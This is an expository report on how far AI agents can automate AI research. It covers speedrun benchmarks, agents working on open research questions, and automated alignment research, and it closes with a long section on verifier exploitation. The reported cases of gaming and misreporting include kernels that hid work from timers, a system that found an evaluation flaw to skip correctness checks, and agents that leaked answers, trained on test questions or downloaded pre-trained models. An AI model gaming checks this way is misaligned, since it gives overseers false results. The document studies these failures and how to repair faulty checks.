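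Developers can also train models on the speedrun directly. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in which the reward depends partly on the time taken to reach the target loss. The agent describes a change in words, and a separate model writes the code. This resembles how AlphaProof practices, except that the feedback comes from a training run instead of Lean. The method reached a lower loss than ordinary reinforcement learning did in the same time. But the speedrun is no longer a fair test of research ability for a model that has practiced on it, and METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether its models have done so.

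*Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes taking a search system that had improved a 32-year-old bound in combinatorics and applying it to the speedrun's optimizer track, using only one or two small GPU machines. So the same system can search in both fields, although the announcement doesn't establish that it does equally well in both.

### What the gains cost

A speedup is hard to interpret without knowing how much room for improvement there was. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program faster. The speedup has risen from about 3-fold to about 52-fold over successive models. Prime Intellect notes that this task runs on CPUs instead of GPUs. A 52-fold speedup is possible only because the original program is very inefficient, so the task measures how well an agent can optimize a program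 with a lot of waste. On the speedrun, contestants had already removed most of the waste before agents tried it.

METR proposes measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget with which the agent and a person would each achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. A horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, as assumed in the apple-picking model.

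To estimate the human effort involved, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on them for a total gain of 9.8 percent, or 14.5 hours per percentage point. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record, and its estimates came to about 16 hours per percentage point after a correction for guessing too low. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1 percent gain. This could easily be too low, because one contributor spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun. That adds 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two reported.

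METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of GPUs, to improve a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each model had 32 GPUs and up to five days. Researchers reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. The two best models did as follows:

| Model | Confirmed gain | Expenditure horizon | If 1% costs people $1,000 | If 1% costs people $10,000 |
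|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 | $120 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 | $160 | $9,400 |

Unlike the confirmed gains, the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Those gains equal about one or two typical human records, while METR estimates all the human work on the speedrun at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speedups of about 0.9 and 0.5 percent. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it had found by studying the timing of individual steps. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and rejected some because they were tuned too closely to the exact target loss. One of these stopped training part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

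These horizons probably understate what agents can do now. METR thinks its setup used GPUs inefficiently, and experiments took up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, but it doubts that fixing this would change the horizons much. A bigger limitation is that METR did not test Fable 5, which closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's experiment. METR also tested agents working alone, so its results don't measure how much agents speed up the people who use them.

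### From small models to large ones

AI companies care about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the speedrun's, and a gain on a small model may disappear long before that size. Wen and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned a range of optimizers and found that the best ones trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. Even moving to different software can make a gain disappear. Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most of them made no meaningful difference.

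Muon belongs to the group whose advantage shrank, but two measurements on small models are evidently too few to extrapolate from. If its advantage kept falling by the same amount each time the model grew twelvefold, it would reach zero at just under 3 billion parameters. Yet METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger, trained them with Muon. This shows that two companies thought Muon was worth using at that size, but it doesn't show how much Muon helps.

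Some ideas for improving training help more at larger scale. According to METR, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the largest improvements in efficiency came from such ideas, including the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. An agent that tests only small models could reject such an idea by mistake, however many seeds it uses. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*^−0.05 with the standard recipe and as 1.02 × *C*^−0.055 with a new one, where *C* is the amount of compute relative to a small run. The new recipe's reducible loss is 2 percent higher on the small run, equal at about 50 times the compute, and 5 percent lower at a million times.

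Developers can catch some of these errors by testing at several sizes. Nanochat's rules require improvements to be principled enough to work across models of different depths. Autoresearch's changes passed such a test when they sped up the 24-layer model. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's earlier improvements came from the speedrun, which suggests that the speedrun's ideas are useful beyond its small model. But these models are tiny by commercial standards, and larger tests cost more, which leaves less money for repeats.

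Scale transfer matters less if agents can work directly on the model that people will use. This is sometimes possible in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, because it takes far less computing than the original training. *Athanor* (2026) reports that four agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, in 104 hours for about $12,000, without using a stronger model as a teacher. Their version scored 67.3 on the tests available to them during development, while Alibaba's own assistant scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. The hidden-test result makes it unlikely that the agents had merely tuned their model to the visible tests, but the 0.3-point margin suggests that the two models are about equally good. The agents also had an advantage,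 because Alibaba's version dates from July 2025 and they could draw on more than a year of later research.

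## Parts of AI research that have no cheap check

An agent that edits a small training run learns within minutes whether the loss fell. Much of AI research has no such feedback. Sometimes a check exists but costs too much to use often, sometimes the result takes months to appear, and sometimes nobody can say exactly what would count as success. More money helps with the first two problems but much less with the third.

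### Cost, delay and missing definitions

The direct way to check a change to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, is to train full-sized models with and without it. This is very expensive because results vary randomly between runs, so each version must be trained many times. On the speedrun, detecting an improvement as large as that variation takes about 13 runs per recipe. If a frontier run cost $100 million and were equally noisy relative to the improvement, the 26 runs needed to compare two recipes would cost $2.6 billion. Developers therefore test changes on small models and hope the results hold for large ones. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, notes that even some engineering has this problem. For example, engineers can speed up a large training run by letting its parts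 work out of step, but this may change how well the model learns, and only an expensive experiment can show by how much.

It takes a long time to check whether a research direction was a good choice. A company that spends half a year on a new way of training agents finds out only at the end whether it chose well, and it never learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Someone who makes two such choices a year sees 20 outcomes in a decade, all of them affected by luck and by how well the team did the work. By comparison, a single Lean process can check thousands of proofs in a day.

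Researchers have no agreed test, even an expensive one, for whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its developers intend. They can count how often a model lies in test conversations, but a low count could mean that the model is honest, that the test left out the situations in which it lies, or that it recognized it was being tested. A failure may appear later, but going any length of time without one doesn't prove that the model is aligned.

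### Software tasks and research tasks

Redwood Research tried the same agent setup on several kinds of work in early 2026. On two very large software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a machine-learning task, improving something people had already optimized well, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. That task also had an easy automatic check, so a missing check cannot explain the difference. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. There was probably also less left to improve.

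According to the post, an easy check is even more useful on the job than in training, because an agent can write tests, see which ones fail and fix its mistakes. In its author's experience, agents do much worse on tasks they can't check themselves, even if the developer can, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The author also estimates that agents can handle tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's standard set when the tasks are easy to check and need no new ideas. These are one person's impressions from a few projects, not a controlled comparison.

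Few AI research tasks meet both conditions. Redwood Research lists fast implementations of a precisely specified network, internal tools, and prompting experiments that a cheap benchmark can score. Most other experiments are expensive to evaluate or require judgment to design and interpret, and Redwood Research expects judgment to improve considerably more slowly than other skills.

### Agents on unanswered research questions

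Kirgis and colleagues tested this judgment directly with the questions behind two unpublished papers. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it learned from. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission:

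| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the personas agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after 5 hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget for model calls unspent.

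Each agent could get criticism by sending drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Lean's error messages show a prover which step failed, but when a reviewer calls the data too narrow, the agent still has to design a better study, which these agents were bad at.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. That did not happen, so most of those who answered, though they knew the field well, had underestimated how good agents had become at the engineering. The median forecast gave the papers a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance.

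A rerun of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software had similar failures, so the model and software probably don't explain the result. But the setup may explain some of it. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that the question remained open, which may have pushed them toward negative results. The experiment also left out Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

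### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. However, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

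Agent time measures effort rather than results. OpenAI calculated its success rates only from tasks whose outcome it could establish, so those rates overrepresent tasks that can be checked. It reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision that commits a team for a month may take only one paragraph. But OpenAI states separately that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

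Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

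Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own role, the index is too high. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics. The rise may also look steeper than the underlying change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

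METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI mainly speeds up Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates measure different things, since models can also improve for reasons other than faster research.

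### Alignment research with and without a score

Some alignment research has a good automatic score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), and obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce it in a small model:

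1. An agent studies earlier results, proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results of its own.
2. AI monitors check that the code matches the paper and uses neither benchmark data nor a stronger model's output.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and rejects the method if general abilities have clearly dropped.
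5. All five agents see the result and start again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes, so an improvement from 60 to 70 percent closes a quarter of the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low when a method makes little progress on any one benchmark. For example, closing 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while closing 50 percent of both gives 0.5.

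For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize, so the variety of the tests seems to matter.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a more even test, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

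An early experiment applied the method to a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar success in research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and a team of agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the score.

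None of these experiments tests whether the scores capture alignment. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks proxies and did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. No benchmark exists for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then be confident in a misaligned model.

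The error rate of alignment tests is hard to estimate. A developer can measure how often a check on arithmetic accepts wrong answers, because the right answers are known. For alignment, researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether their tests find it, but they can't plant faults they haven't imagined. If all the tests miss the same kind of fault, running more of them doesn't help.

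### Attempts to build the missing checks

The most direct substitute for an expert is a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. The benchmark MLR-Bench uses such rubrics to grade research on 201 workshop topics. Kirgis and colleagues compared AI reviews with those of their two experts. They matched eight of the experts' main criticisms, such as a complaint about hand-picked traits, with similar comments in the agents' final self-reviews. But the AI reviews listed these flaws among many minor ones and mostly gave a "Weak Reject" where the experts gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

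Agreement on two bad papers shows little, because a judge that rejected everything would have agreed too. Agreement rates can mislead even with thousands of papers. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers and half of the accepted ones, so each must have accepted about a quarter. A program that rejected every paper would therefore disagree with either committee about as often as the committees disagreed with each other. A better test is how often a judge ranks a paper that experts accepted above one they rejected.

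A judge's score can also rise without the research getting better. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which agents could use only ideas that a model judge rated as novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the automated audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

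Predictions of experimental results can be checked more reliably, because the experiments eventually show whether they were right. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which methods will work, so that expensive runs go to the most promising ones. Anthropic has tested a related skill. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and the later Mythos Preview won 64 percent, each with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it does not show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general. No one carried out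 Claude's suggestions to see whether they worked.

Replication has the clearest standard of correctness, since the original paper reports the expected results. CORE-Bench gives an agent a published paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But replication doesn't involve choosing a question or designing a study, which is where the agents given unpublished questions failed.

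### The same gaps in mathematics

Mathematics also has no check for choosing problems or building theories. AI systems still made rapid progress there, largely because people had already supplied the questions. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labor for AI research, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Anthropic says that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents could do most of the work without choosing a research direction.

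The comparison with theorem proving is weaker where a benchmark stands in for the real goal. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis settles the question, but a perfect score on a deception benchmark does not establish that a model is honest. Chen and colleagues note that people also have to select new benchmark tasks as models become more capable. By contrast, a conjecture that Erdős posed decades ago is still a fair test if nobody has solved it.

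Steady progress may also be hard to see on tasks without a check. Suppose a research project has ten parts, all of which must go right, and a model gets each part right with probability *q*, independently of the others. It completes the project with probability *q*^10, which is 0.1 percent for *q* = 0.5, 11 percent for *q* = 0.8 and 60 percent for *q* = 0.95. Someone who looks only at finished projects would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. But one weak skill can keep the completion rate low. If a model does nine parts right 99 percent of the time but recognizes a dead end only 5 percent of the time, it completes about 4.6 percent of projects, and perfecting the other nine parts would raise that only to 5 percent.

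The experiment with unpublished papers contains some hidden progress of this kind. In trial runs with its reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. It did better with extended reasoning. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset for the tables question, where Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. An accept-or-reject verdict would not show either improvement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. If the weak skills are improving too, experts' scores for quality and originality should rise before any paper is good enough to accept.

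## How systems exploit faulty checks in proving and code optimization

A system's score can also rise because it has found a flaw in the check. This is verifier exploitation, and it differs from an honest error, in which a system attempts the task, gets it wrong and passes the check by luck. An exploit relies on the flaw, so it will probably pass again. Exploitation can arise without anyone intending it. If a prover happens to write a step that Lean's tools wrongly accept, training on accepted proofs teaches it to write more steps like it.

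### How optimization finds rare flaws

Suppose a system can't solve a problem, and the check wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of its attempts. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 0.1 percent, a single wrong attempt almost never passes, but 1,000 have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false pass, and 10,000 make one nearly certain. To keep the chance below 1 percent over 10,000 attempts, the check could accept only about one wrong attempt in a million. Provers easily make this many attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes training rounds with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts per round.

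One model's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the real chance may be lower than the formula gives. But training can make it much higher. If a model uses a trick in 0.1 percent of its attempts and each round of training doubles the odds, it uses the trick in about half of them after ten rounds.

Numerical scores add another problem, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose 99 kernels run exactly as fast as the baseline, and a timing fault makes one more appear 100 times as fast. The search will pick that kernel. The average speedup will be 1.99, which looks like a doubling, while the median stays at 1.

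### Formal statements that are wrong

In mathematics, the weakest point is usually the translation of a problem into Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found several ways for a translation to go wrong:

- It can leave out part of the task. One problem asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version asks only for the inequality.
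- Lean's arithmetic can change the meaning. Natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. Dividing by zero gives zero.
- The assumptions can contradict each other. A problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, assumed that a sequence had no period smaller than a given number, but the definition made this impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.
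- The original can be wrong. A problem in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, swaps two variables in the solution to an equation, and even a perfect translation would preserve the mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such faults and ran them on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, many of them duplicates. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. Most flagged only possible faults, such as a division whose divisor might be zero, but 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Half of these concerned axioms in ProverBench. If an axiom asserts the statement to be proved, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it.

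Errors in a benchmark's problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any because the statements could not be proved. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, some statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the scores of the provers tested. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

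The same thing has happened with an open problem, Erdős problem 124. Aristotle proved a formal version that was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial. Aristotle correctly proved the statement it was given, so the error was in the statement. A surprisingly short proof can therefore be a warning that the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

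### Unfinished proofs and bugs in Lean's tools

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, the software around the proof checker can mistakenly report success. The best-known case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which came in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to the original paper, the smaller model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 of 658. The paper called this "skill discovery by reinforcement learning" and noted that the smaller model, unlike the larger one, often used facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

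Two of the small model's published proofs contain `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful lemma while someone is writing a proof. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that leaving it in a finished proof has the same effect as `sorry`, so the proofs are incomplete. Lean should have warned about this, but in versions before 4.20.0 a bug could suppress the warning, and Lean's tools then reported success for a theorem that had never passed the proof checker. DeepSeek had used version 4.9.0. The facts about cardinal numbers apparently helped trigger the bug, as Rute (2025) pointed out on the Lean community's chat server.

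Readers caught the fault within days of the paper's release. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, relaying suspicions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck its proofs on every benchmark and to have PutnamBench's maintainer verify the solutions. DeepSeek then revised the paper. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that the bug no longer affects the results in the second version, and compares its own results with those. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) credits DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with solving 47 PutnamBench problems, while the original paper claimed 49 at the same budget.

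Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three false proofs, two on PutnamBench and one on MiniF2F. These are enough to discredit the supposed new skill, but they don't show that all 13 extra solutions were false. The headline results barely changed; one MiniF2F problem is worth only 0.4 percentage points.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of bug, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem this way.

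The proof checker was not at fault. Lean lets users save time by trusting the result of a compiled program, and it records this trust as an extra axiom. The false proof used Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth for the compiled code, so a policy that allows only the standard three would have rejected it. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

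### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

A correct theorem with a correct formal proof can still mislead people about the paper that comes with it. OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes code as a formalization of the results in its paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ.

One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of an equation's solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. The paper's proof adds up terms that shrink with the third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof needs terms that shrink with the fourth power, which requires another derivative. The Lean bound on the fluid's pressure also contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and the Lean proof of it is substantially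 different.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code confirms the paper's final theorem but not its written proof, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. As an example, they give a false proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The false proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct form is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the false proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

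According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem and that the mismatch between the code and the paper is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and the other needs ordinary review. The mismatch is a specification gap, and there is no evidence that the models were exploiting it. But a system that only has to produce code that compiles has no incentive to keep that code close to the paper.

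Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They classify the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one file of code. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes.

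### Kernels that only seemed fast

In code optimization, either the correctness test or the timer can fail. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025 and said the system wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers soon tested the published code and found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the baseline. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reported the company's explanation that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid some correctness checks. Sakana apologized, said it had made the evaluation more robust, and promised to revise its paper.

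A GPU can work on several queues of operations at once, but the timer in the CUDA-L1 project measured only one. During training, the model learned to move work to another queue, where it wasn't timed. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels did this, producing a false average speedup of 18x. The fix is to stop the timer only when every queue has finished. The first version of the paper still claimed an average speedup of 17.7x, and a later version lowered this to 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x.

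KernelBench also had some tasks where every correct output was close to zero, so a kernel that ignored its input and returned zeros could pass with a tolerance of 0.01. METR removed tasks of this kind before using the benchmark in 2025. Random inputs don't expose this flaw, because the outputs barely depend on the input. A developer has to look at the outputs or test whether a deliberately useless program passes.

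These faults are harder to rule out than the ones in Lean. Another program can examine a proof later, but a running time has to be measured while the code runs on a particular machine. The code under test often shares memory, a processor and a clock with the code that tests it. Rerunning a kernel in a fresh process on another machine removes some of this sharing, but it doesn't prove that the timer measures all the work.

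### Checks that reject right answers

Faulty checks can also make systems look worse than they are. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real problems in software projects, and the projects' own tests are used to check the fixes. A test may reject a good solution for lacking a detail that wasn't in the problem description, such as the exact wording of an error message.

OpenAI has audited these tests twice. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks that seemed sound. In the second audit, in February 2026, OpenAI reviewed the 138 of those 500 that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.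 That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, even though OpenAI had already screened it for this fault.

The second audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because when a test accepts only one particular solution, a model that remembers it will outscore a model that works out a different correct one.

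In FrontierMath, a program compares a model's final answer with a stored one, which is an exact check only if the stored answer is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems. Training a model on a problem with a wrong stored answer rewards it for giving that answer.

Random false rejections do little harm in training, but these are systematic, so they remove whole problems or steer the model toward odd solutions. Strong models can help find them, because when several fail a task in the same way, the task may be faulty rather than the models weak. OpenAI chose which 138 tasks to audit on this basis. But this kind of audit finds only the faults that lower scores, because it doesn't check tasks that every model passes.

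### Which repairs scale

Developers have several ways to repair faulty checks. They differ in what they catch and in how much human work each new task needs.

| Repair | Catches | Misses | Human work per new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a proof's axioms | Added axioms, unfinished steps, reliance on compiled code | Wrong statements | None |
| Independent proof checker | Bugs in one proof checker | Wrong statements, bugs that both share | None |
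| Comparison with a frozen statement | Changes that a prover makes to the statement | Mistakes in the frozen statement | Review of one statement |
| Search for counterexamples | Some false or contradictory statements | True statements that are too weak | Repair of what it finds |
| Hidden tests | Code tuned to the visible tests | Inputs that neither set of tests covers | New tests |
| Human audit | Any kind of fault, including a badly chosen goal | Whatever the auditors overlook | Hours of expert time |

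The repairs that need no human work are all specific to proofs. Once someone has built a second proof checker, it can check a million proofs as easily as one. According to Hindustan Times, people have written versions of Lean's proof checker in several programming languages. The Lean community's comparator tool combines several of these repairs. It compares the statement, allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that it misses some problems, such as the `apply?` bug, and recommend using patched versions of Lean as well. *ProofGate* also searches for counterexamples and scores how well each formal statement matches the original problem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) likewise argues for auditing proofs at the level of the proof checker.

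Checking whether a statement matches its intended meaning is harder to automate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to find faults in 92 translated problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right, or about three false alarms for every real fault. Such warnings can still save work when most problems are sound. The models were much better at spotting a missing condition than at judging whether a complicated formula had kept its meaning.

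Hidden tests become less useful with repeated use, because an agent that learns after each attempt whether it passed can adapt to them as it does to visible tests. Developers therefore need to use hidden tests rarely or keep writing new ones. Hidden tests worked in the Athanor experiment, where the agents didn't know that the second set of tests existed.

Human audits are the only repair that lets people question the goal itself, but they are slow, especially when the material is long, and the two SWE-bench audits show that they are unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct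 before releasing it.

The two fields differ most in how widely a repair applies. Every Lean proof depends on the same small proof checker, so fixing a bug there protects every later theorem. In AI research, each kernel, benchmark and training task has its own evaluator, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. If each new evaluator had a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, a project with 50 evaluators would have a 99.5 percent chance of containing at least one. Mathematics has a milder form of this difficulty, because each new problem needs its own formal statement, but experts can review a statement once and then use it for any number of attempted proofs.

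### Whether stronger models exploit checks more

A stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one misses, but it may have less need to exploit them because it can do more of the tasks honestly. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a chapter on a personal website, reviews experiments from 2026 and concludes that exploitation becomes more common and more subtle as models improve. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, which asks AI systems to build a working agent, one system that couldn't solve its task honestly made error messages leak the answers. In PostTrainBench, a test of post-training, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone had already trained. Researchers found these cases by reading the agents' records, not from the scores.

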